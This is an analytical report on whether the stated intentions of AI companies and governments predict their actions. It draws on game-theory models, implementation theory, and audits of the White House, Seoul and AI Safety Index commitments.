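# How well the stated intentions of AI labs and governments predict what they do

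## What counts as a stated intention, and how it is checked against action

A stated intention is a public statement by an organization about what it will do, aims to do, or will do if some condition is met. AI companies and governments state their intentions in safety pledges, research goals, plans for data centers, export rules and national strategies. Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give these statements, and the results so far are mixed. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

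The two cases are too different to show that OpenAI keeps its word and Anthropic doesn't. OpenAI named a goal that it said it might miss, and then judged its own success. Anthropic made a promise that applied only under certain conditions, and it gave its reasons when it withdrew the promise. Comparing such cases requires sorting the statements by kind, sorting what followed, and deciding what to count.

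The companies are mostly the frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others), which train the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on which advanced chips companies may export. Many national governments also publish AI strategies, which list what their ministries and agencies plan to fund, build or regulate.

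### Kinds of statement

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen, without a promise to bring it about. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be less than a decade away. OpenAI's work affects whether that comes true, but Pachocki did not commit the company to anything.

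A target is a goal with a date that the speaker does not promise to meet. OpenAI's 2026 goal for an AI research intern is a target, so missing the date would not have broken a promise. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote in the post announcing it that "we may totally fail at this goal," as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

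A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. Fifteen companies made a set of these commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, they promised to have internal and external testers attack their models and to offer rewards to people who report weaknesses. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the promises last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force.

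A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if something happens. Anthropic made one in its original safety framework (a company's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results). The framework, as quoted by PC Gamer, "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the labs' safety practices, recommends promises of this form because people disagree about how dangerous AI will be, and a lab can agree to act on a warning sign without agreeing that the sign will appear. It also suggests a variant in which a lab promises to take a burdensome step if all its rivals give assurances that they will too. Anthropic's policy later included a condition about rivals too. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company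 lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Many readers had missed the footnote and taken the promise as binding.

Spending guidance is a listed company's published estimate of its future spending. In October 2026 Meta put its capital spending for the year at $135 billion to $145 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Companies often revise guidance during the year, and an October estimate is much easier to get right than a January one, so a checker has to say which version is being compared with actual spending.

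Governments' stated intentions also vary in firmness. A government may still change or abandon a draft rule, such as China's plan to control exports of 23 AI technologies, which AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported in October. A rule in force has legal effect. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule published in January, moved license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Some of the intention still remains to be tested, because the rule settles how officials are supposed to treat an application but not how many licenses they will grant or how many chips will ship.

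### Possible outcomes

The simplest outcome is "done on time", meaning that the speaker did what the statement described by the date it gave. Two other outcomes, "done late" and "done in part", often occur together. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued that January, and that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the formal steps to remove it, as the law firm Pillsbury explained. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, 18 months after the announcement, but kept a few provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The announcement had in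 effect contained two intentions. Commerce stopped enforcement at once, but it rescinded the rule late and only in part, so a checker who scored the announcement as a single item would have had to choose between those outcomes.

Labs and governments also change their plans. Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, publishing the new policy with an account of what had and had not worked in the old one (Anthropic 2026). A draft of the new American chip rule went to other agencies for review on February 26, 2026, and the Commerce Department withdrew it on March 13. The government gave no reason in its posting, Reuters reported (Freifeld 2026). The withdrawal was visible because a public website lists rules under review, whereas a company can drop a plan by never mentioning it again.

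If the condition attached to a commitment is never met, the promise is untested and should not be counted as either kept or broken. It can also be hard to tell whether the condition has been met. Anthropic wrote that its models had clearly approached some of its danger thresholds, but that tests could not settle whether they had passed them. Williams and Freund report that, in its case for changing the policy, the company said the old version gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

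Finally, outsiders cannot observe some actions. The White House signatories promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave most of the 16 companies a zero on this promise. A zero means they did not find sufficient evidence in the company's own publications. Some of those companies may protect their weights well but choose not to disclose how.

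### The fulfillment rate depends on the counting

The fulfillment rate is the share of statements of a given kind that the speaker carried out. Suppose a company made 20 promises, all now due. It kept 9 on time and 4 late, and withdrew or dropped 3. No public evidence shows whether it kept the other 4.

| Treatment of the 4 unobservable promises | Only on-time promises count as kept | Late promises count too |
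|---|---|---|
| Counted as broken | 9 of 20 (45%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Left out | 9 of 16 (56%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Counted as kept | 13 of 20 (65%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

The same company keeps fewer than half of its promises or more than four-fifths of them, depending on which of the six figures is used. All six are arithmetically correct. Someone forecasting whether a thing will exist by a certain month needs the left-hand column, while someone who cares only whether it happens eventually can use the right-hand one. The gap between the top and bottom rows comes from missing information, which only better disclosure can supply.

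Counting promises that do not apply to a company can change a score just as much. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, companies scored highest by a wide margin on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognize them, with an average of 92.2%. Half of the companies got credit for this even though they made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which was still the highest average for any of the eight commitments.

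### A kept promise may tell a forecaster nothing

A forecaster wants to know how informative a statement is, meaning how much more likely the action is after the statement than it would have been without it. In practice, the baseline is the probability a well-informed person would have given the action before hearing the promise. Promises can have a high fulfillment rate and still be uninformative. Three invented examples show how much the two measures can differ.

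| Promise | Estimate before the promise | Fulfillment rate of such promises | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what each new model can do | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
| Let outside experts test each new model | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Delay any release that fails a safety test | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

Companies in this example nearly always keep the first promise, so it would come top in a ranking by how often promises are kept, but hearing it shouldn't change a forecast. They break the third promise more than two-thirds of the time, yet hearing it should make a forecaster consider a delay six times as likely as before.

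The first row has a close counterpart in the White House audit. All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers what the model can do, whether or not the company has signed a commitment.

Nobody can observe the same company with and without its promise, so a checker has to compare its actions with what it did earlier, or with what similar companies did without promising anything. Both comparisons are unreliable because companies choose which promises to make. The seven companies that signed the White House list in July 2023 averaged 69.0% in the audit, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the head start explains the gap. They suspect that the first group's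 business practices already fitted the promises better. If they are right, signing early helped predict how a company would act, even if it changed nobody's behavior.

### Four traps

When a promise is vague, the same conduct can count as keeping it or breaking it. Wang and colleagues split the White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two of them separately answered all 30 for each company. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%), and the team names ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. One question was whether a company protects children. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have reached the opposite answer from the same facts. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down what would count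 as success before looking at what happened, and by giving little weight to promises too vague for anyone to do so.

In self-grading, the organization that made a promise also defines success and reports the result. OpenAI reported that it had reached its research intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. That may be compatible with the word "intern", since human interns need help too, but only OpenAI judged whether the goal had been met. Anthropic's new policy also contains public goals on which the company will grade itself, which Williams and Freund call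 "grading its own homework". Self-graded results can be true, but they tend to look weaker when outsiders check them. For example, Salesforce counted its program of rewards for reporting security flaws toward its White House promises, but Wang and colleagues did not award the point because the company had not said that the program covered its AI systems.

Lists of broken promises also mislead because they don't show how many promises were made. Ten broken promises are much worse out of 12 than out of 200. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, after Anthropic's withdrawal, some observers decided that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. But the same policy had also required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft for more dangerous models. Anthropic put these in place in May 2025 and kept them when it dropped the pause. A list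 of broken promises would include the pause and leave out the safeguards. AI Lab Watch took the better approach of trying to list all the labs' notable commitments, and asked readers to send in any it had missed.

The last mistake is to score statements before their deadlines. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher, is due in March 2028, so its report of "strong progress" is neither a success nor a failure. Leaving out pending promises can also bias the result. If a company makes ten promises for 2028 and has kept three of them by the end of 2026, counting only the settled cases gives a score of three out of three. It is safer to count only promises whose deadlines have passed, including those that the speaker kept early. Open-ended promises have no deadline, so the checker has to choose one, and the choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on December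 31, 2024, which gave the first White House signatories about 17 months to act. Apple had about five months and scored lowest, at 13.3%.

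## Why a statement may or may not predict action: theory

Speakers may not act on a stated intention because they did not mean it or changed course, because institutions blocked them, or because they lacked the means. Economists and political scientists modeled all three causes long before AI companies made safety pledges, and forecasters can use these models to judge which statements to believe.

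### Sincerity when talk is free

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that some cheap talk can still be believable. In their model, a sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender has no reason to lie if their interests are identical, but the messages are no more informative than "babbling" if their interests are exactly opposed, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains. The interests of a lab and its regulator usually fall somewhere between these extremes.

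Suppose a lab knows how many days it would hold back a model that failed a safety test. The regulator, who considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, wants to guess correctly. The lab wants the guess to be 10 days too high, which would earn it lighter supervision, but not much higher than that, because the regulator would then count on a delay that never comes. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the regulator's guess and the guess that side wants. The lab cannot credibly state an exact number. If the regulator believed it, the lab would add 10 days. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the lab would add 20, and so on.

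A vaguer message can be honest. Suppose the lab can say only "short delay" or "long delay". The regulator takes "short" to mean 0 to 30 days and "long" to mean 30 to 100, and guesses the midpoints, 15 and 65. A lab that would delay for 20 days wants the regulator to guess 30. The guess is 15 days too low if the lab says "short" and 35 days too high if it says "long", so it says "short". A lab that would delay for 40 days wants a guess of 50, which is closer to 65 than to 15, so it says "long". Neither lab gains by lying, so the regulator can believe both.

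Lecture slides from Columbia University derive the rule behind these cutoffs, which is that neighboring categories differ in width by four times the gap between what the two sides want. In the example that is 40 days, the difference between a category 30 days wide and one 70 days wide. If the gap shrinks to 5 days, the lab can use three categories (roughly 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100). If it grows to 25 days or more, the lab's statement conveys no information. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the receiver can learn more from talk when the two sides' preferences are more alike. The categories are widest at the end toward which the speaker wants to exaggerate, so the strongest claims are the least precise.

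Lying usually has some consequence for the speaker. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, at one end of a range, and models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie at the other. Companies' statements fall between the two at different points. A false figure in a report to investors can bring a lawsuit, while a sentence praising the company's safety culture almost never will.

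### Making a promise expensive to break

Speakers can make a statement more believable by giving something up or putting something at risk. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for national leaders to do this. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they back down, such as the anger of voters who heard a public threat. They can also sink costs by spending resources at the start, for instance by mobilizing troops.

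Both work for a lab too. Two hypothetical labs are each considering a pledge to delay any model that fails a safety test, and both expect their next model to fail. A delay would lose either lab $100 million in sales. The careful lab thinks releasing the model would later do the lab $120 million of damage, while the hurried lab puts the damage at $10 million. A pledge that people believe brings either lab $20 million in goodwill before the test (easier hiring, lighter supervision) and another $40 million afterward if the lab keeps it. The table gives each lab's payoff in millions of dollars, compared with releasing the model on time without a pledge.

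| Choice | Careful lab | Hurried lab |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge, release | 0 | 0 |
| No pledge, delay | +20 | −90 |
| Pledge, then delay | +80 | −30 |
| Pledge, then release | +20 | +20 |

As long as the pledge is free, both labs make it, but only the careful lab keeps it. The hurried lab releases the model for the $20 million. Listeners cannot tell which kind of lab is making the pledge, and once they notice this, they will offer less goodwill in return.

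A lab could tie its hands by signing contracts that require it to pay customers $30 million if it breaks the pledge. The hurried lab would then lose $10 million by pledging and releasing, instead of gaining $20 million, so it makes no pledge. The careful lab signs because it never expects to pay. If the penalty were only $10 million, the hurried lab would still gain $10 million by pledging and breaking its word.

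Now suppose there are no such contracts, but people believe a pledge only from a lab that has already spent $40 million on an outside testing center, which is a sunk cost. The careful lab ends up with $40 million, which is still more than the $20 million it would get by delaying without a pledge. The hurried lab would lose $20 million by building the center, so it does not build one. The pledge again separates the two labs, but this time the careful lab has to spend money to be believed.

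In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) points out that mobilizing an army sends both kinds at once, since the state pays for it whatever happens and also becomes more likely to win a war. In a model that includes both effects, leaders can bluff. A half-built data center also combines the two, because the money is already spent and finishing the building now costs less than starting another. Tests of whether voters punish leaders who back down have also been inconclusive, partly because leaders who expect a heavy punishment avoid making the threat.

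Conditional commitments have a further weakness, which is that a promise to act on an unlikely danger is weak evidence about the lab that makes it. If the next model in the example had only a 10% chance of failing its test, the hurried lab would have a 90% chance of collecting all $60 million of goodwill without having to delay anything. Pledging would then be worth about $53 million to it on average, even with the $30 million penalty. No penalty would be large enough to keep it from pledging, although one above $50 million would make it honor the pledge if the model did fail.

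### Sincere promises that stop being worth keeping

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that a promise can fail even when the speaker meant it, understood the situation and never changed goals. In one of their examples, the government would rather nobody lived on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build dams or levees there, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building houses there would have avoided the expense.

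Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, taking past decisions as given and assuming that later decisions follow the same principle. The best overall plan often fails this test. A promise is valuable partly because other people act on the expectation that it will be kept. By the time it falls due, they have already acted, so a decision maker who considers only future effects ignores that value. Their main example was inflation. If workers and firms expect stable prices, a government can briefly lower unemployment with a burst of inflation. But workers and firms learn to expect the burst, and the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment as before.

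A third lab shows how this could happen with a safety pledge. It estimates the damage from releasing the model at $50 million. Pledging and then delaying would leave it $10 million better off than staying silent, so it makes the pledge in good faith. Then the model fails its test. The lab already has the first $20 million of goodwill, and delaying would now leave it $10 million worse off than releasing, so it releases the model. If people had foreseen this, they would have offered no goodwill, and the lab would have missed the $10 million it could have gained by keeping its promise.

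The $30 million contract would have helped this lab, because it would have made the promise worth keeping. A sincere lab therefore has a reason to want to be bound by its promise, and one that turns down an easy way to bind itself gives some evidence about its intentions. The evidence is weak because a lab that promises to act on a safety test may later learn that the test measures the wrong thing, and Kydland and Prescott deliberately left such ignorance out of their argument. The lab then has an honest reason to change course, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is acting for that reason or for convenience.

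Sometimes a promise is worth keeping only if rivals keep theirs, which makes it a collective action problem. Suppose a lab that delays a release gains $10 million if its rival also delays, but loses $40 million if the rival releases. If the lab releases while its rival delays, it gains $5 million, and if both release, neither gains or loses anything. The lab should then delay only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will. With three rivals, each 95% likely to delay independently of the others, the chance that all three delay is only 86%. If one rival's release is enough to cause the loss, the lab should release, even though all three rivals would probably have delayed. The problem gets worse if releasing alone gains more than $10 million, because a lab then does better by breaking its promise even if it is certain that its rival will keep its own. Anthropic made a collective action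 argument when it withdrew its promise to pause.

### Seventy approvals

Governments can want something for years and still not get it done. In the 1960s the US Economic Development Administration tried to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California, by paying for an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. It had the money, local leaders seemed to like the plan, and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years the agency had carried out almost none of the plan, as O'Toole recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*.

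In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) blamed the program's failure on the number of agreements it needed. They counted about 70. If each agreement has a 99% chance and none affects the others, the chance of getting them all is 0.99^70, or about 49%. At 95% each it is about 3%, and at 90% it is less than one in a thousand, so a plan can fail even if nobody opposes it.

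Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, replied that approvals are not independent and that officials can improve the odds by asking again after a refusal, bundling several approvals into one bargain, or winning over a few important people first so that others follow. Illustrative figures, all starting from a 90% chance of approval, show how much these tactics could change the result.

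| Tactic | Assumption | Chance of getting all 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | One attempt at each approval | 0.06% |
| Persistence | A second attempt after any refusal, also at 90% | 49% |
| Packaging | Seven bundles of ten approvals, each bundle at 90% | 48% |
| Bandwagon | Ten approvals at 90%, after which the other 60 rise to 99.9% | 33% |

Bowen's other tactic is to shrink the policy, giving up part of the plan to save the rest. Hill and Hupe, in their textbook *Implementing Public Policy*, also credit Bowen with the point that the same agencies deal with each other repeatedly. An official who blocks a colleague's program today may need that colleague's signature next year, so cooperation is more likely than the multiplication implies.

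The original arithmetic is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. More than twenty years later, Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, observed that the idea was still common among policymakers but that researchers had hardly investigated it since Bowen. The method also lets a forecaster make any plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps and giving each one a chance of failure. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded, which usually makes the later steps look much more likely to succeed.

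Even so, persistence takes time. A second attempt at an approval may be as likely to succeed as the first, but it comes months later, so a long chain of approvals is a better reason to expect delay than failure. The outcome also depends on who pushes for the policy. Hill and Hupe describe how Frank Lanterman, a California politician, spent the last part of his career working through the daily obstacles to a mental health reform, influencing appointments and seeking new laws where he needed them. The chain ends with the officials who handle individual cases. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that their routines effectively become the policy. An export rule that calls for case-by-case review leaves a lot to the discretion of such officials.

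### When the means run out

A capacity limit is a shortage of staff, money, power, chips or know-how that keeps an organization from carrying out a plan it still wants to carry out. Organizations run into such limits partly because they plan badly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Planners picture the steps to success and don't consider how long other people's projects took. Large construction projects have a long record of overruns.

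Part of the error comes from how people combine probabilities. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the chance that three independent events would all happen. That chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the people consistently kept their answers within this limit. As a group, they greatly overestimated the combined probability. People who judge a plan as a whole therefore tend to overestimate its chance of success, while those who multiply a long list of pessimistic guesses tend to underestimate it.

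The owner of a project can be sincere, face no opposition and estimate every part without bias, and still announce a date that it will almost certainly miss. For example, a data center may need land, a permit, electricity, chips and trained staff. Its owner expects each of them in 12 months, and each is as likely to come early as late. The data center can't open until it has all five, however early some of them arrive. If their timings are independent, the chance that all five are ready in 12 months is one in 32, or about 3%.

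A developer can also rationally announce projects that it does not expect to finish. Suppose it wants two sites, each site it proposes has a 20% chance of getting the power and permits it needs, and each proposal costs $2 million. A finished site is worth $50 million, so each proposal has an expected profit of $8 million. If the developer announces ten sites, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one and a 62% chance of getting at least two. On average it will build two of the ten, a fulfillment rate of 20%, even though it has not lied or made a mistake. A forecast of its computing power that counts all ten sites would therefore be too high.

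### Predictions for AI statements

These theories disagree enough for the record of AI companies and governments to test them.

| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Labs with strong and weak safety practices use much the same lofty language, and admissions of weakness are more accurate than boasts | Labs with warmer language also do better in audits |
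| Costly signals | Plans with money spent or penalties signed go ahead more often than plans that exist only in a press release | Both kinds go ahead equally often |
| Time inconsistency | Labs weaken conditional commitments when the condition comes close | Labs weaken them just as often when the condition is remote |
| Collective action | Labs drop expensive promises when rivals do, and keep cheap ones regardless | Labs keep expensive promises after rivals have dropped theirs |
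| Chain of approvals | Governments quickly do what one official can order, and are late with what many bodies must approve | The number of approvals makes no difference to timing |
| Planning fallacy | Projects finish late far more often than early, above all where many inputs must arrive together | Early and late finishes are about equally common |
| Many announcements at once | Developers with the longest lists of projects build the smallest share of them | The share stays the same however long the list is |

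A single failure often fits several rows. A data center that does not open on time may have lost a permit fight, run short of transformers, or been the eighth of ten planned sites, one its developer never expected to finish. The developer's next steps can help distinguish these explanations. A developer blocked by institutions tends to reapply, sue or lobby. One that lacks the means usually keeps spending and gives a new date, and one that never meant to finish is more likely to stop mentioning the project. These signs are far from perfect, because a developer that has lost interest can also blame the permit office.

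## Audits that score AI companies against their safety pledges

Outsiders have checked AI companies' safety pledges in three main ways. A university team looked for public evidence that companies were keeping the promises they made to the White House in 2023. Other groups checked which companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and what the frameworks contained. A panel of experts grades companies' overall safety practices, including those of companies that promised very little.

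### Promises to the White House

The eight White House commitments cover red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), rewards for reporting flaws, securing model weights, marking AI-generated content, sharing information about dangers, public reporting on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and work on society's greatest challenges. Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no questions from the commitments. They answered the questions using the 16 companies' own papers, policies and web pages, not leaks or news reports, and used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed.

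The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with four points. The average varies slightly between versions of the paper, with the abstract giving 52% on the journal's website and 54% in the conference text.

The figures for protecting model weights differ more. The abstracts give an average of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, while the score table gives 23%, with ten scoring zero. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has full marks in the table but is listed among the zeros in the paper's introduction. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments with either figure.

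Companies did much better on the easy parts of a promise than on the hard parts. All 16 got the point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they all belonged to a consortium that the US government's AI Safety Institute organized. Only seven got the point for joining a forum whose members share information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the institute test their models.

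Averaging the scores in the table by commitment shows where the seven companies that signed in July 2023 did better than the eight that signed in September.

| Commitment | Signed July 2023 | Signed September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 38% |
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% |
| Research on risks to society | 71% | 41% |
| Weight security | 38% | 13% |
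| Public reporting | 76% | 61% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 97% |

The date of signing may have little to do with the scores. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, the same as the two lowest September signers. One early signer outside the Forum is too few to separate the effect of signing early from that of being a leading developer, but Inflection's score suggests that signing early was not enough for a high score.

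### What the White House scores can't show

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could fulfill the other seven without disclosing that it had and score zero on all of them, so a zero on any of those seven does not prove that the company broke its promise.

The points companies did earn are weak evidence too that they kept their promises, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts and gave credit for meeting a minimal standard where a promise was vague. The true fulfillment rate could be higher or lower than 53%.

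How much some companies had promised is also debatable. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the signer's own best model. Under a literal reading, a September signer that never trained a better model had few obligations. The team instead scored each company's flagship model, which is a sensible way to compare companies but a looser test of whether they kept their promises.

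The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed the companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before they signed and none for companies that never did. The search query covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about half a year before the first signatures, so a company could earn a point for work it had finished before it promised anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they are doing anything they would not have done anyway.

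### Who published a framework after Seoul

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. That promise is much easier to check. Three days before the deadline, the British government added more companies to its list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which now has 20.

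METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published safety frameworks in the March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and gave the same number in December 2025.

| Published a framework by December 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 01.ai, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

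Eight signers had not published a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) points out that these included all three Chinese signers (01.ai, MiniMax and Zhipu), but the other five are American, French, South Korean and Emirati. At least one of the eight, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework as of June 3, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

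Some of the twelve companies may have missed the deadline by days or weeks, since METR's counts don't give exact publication dates. But the total did not rise between March and December, so a company that had published nothing a month after the deadline was unlikely to publish anything that year.

The timing is also the best evidence in any of these audits that a pledge changed what companies did. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, though it may have missed some. The number rose to twelve by March 2025 and then stayed there for nine months, which is hard to explain without the deadline. All twelve frameworks came from companies that had signed the pledge, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not, still had none in June 2026. Companies that already planned to write a framework were probably more willing to sign, so the pledge doesn't fully explain the increase.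 Anthropic, for example, had published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul.

### What the frameworks contain

The Seoul commitments, as Zhang and colleagues quote them, also required companies that signed to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

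The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 signers nine days after the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. Six of the ten never published a framework, and the other four, including Meta and xAI, apparently fell short because of what their frameworks said or left out.

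METR records which elements each framework contains, and its December 2025 table allows a stricter count across all 20 signers.

| Test | Signers that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 | 60% |
| Framework includes capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| It also gives conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 | 30% |

The fulfillment rate in the last row is half that in the first, even though METR checked only whether each element was present, not its quality. The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

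*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) applies a harsher test. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices among the twelve would score 54%, so unrealistic criteria do not fully explain the low scores. But 18% is not a fulfillment rate, because the companies did not promise at Seoul to match the nuclear industry.

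The findings about wording matter more for a forecaster. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as important as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. Meta's framework promised protection against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves Meta to decide what is practicable. A company can thus keep its promise to publish a framework while filling it with promises that are very hard to break.

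Chinese companies' domestic pledges have the same weakness as the White House pledges. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models' safety before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, in which only three of 13 developers had published results from risk evaluations. The other ten may have run evaluations without publishing the results.

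### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers looked at evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave the companies letter grades, which the institute averaged. The institute also sent the companies a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

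| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade, December 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not included | No |

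Grades were highest for sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+ and no company failed. They were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very capable AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade there, a D+, and six companies got an F.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, or describing them may raise the score. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, but their scores are almost identical, so answering alone can't raise a score much.

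The reviewers graded companies' practices against a fixed standard rather than checking whether they kept their promises, so a company that promises little and keeps its word can still fail. Broken promises do count against a company, and the reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute also concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is the panel's judgment about three companies and is not based on a count of kept and broken promises.

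Axios notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. A less concerned panel would probably have given higher grades, so conclusions should not depend much on whether Anthropic deserves a C+ or a B. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one or two severe reviewers lowered the averages.

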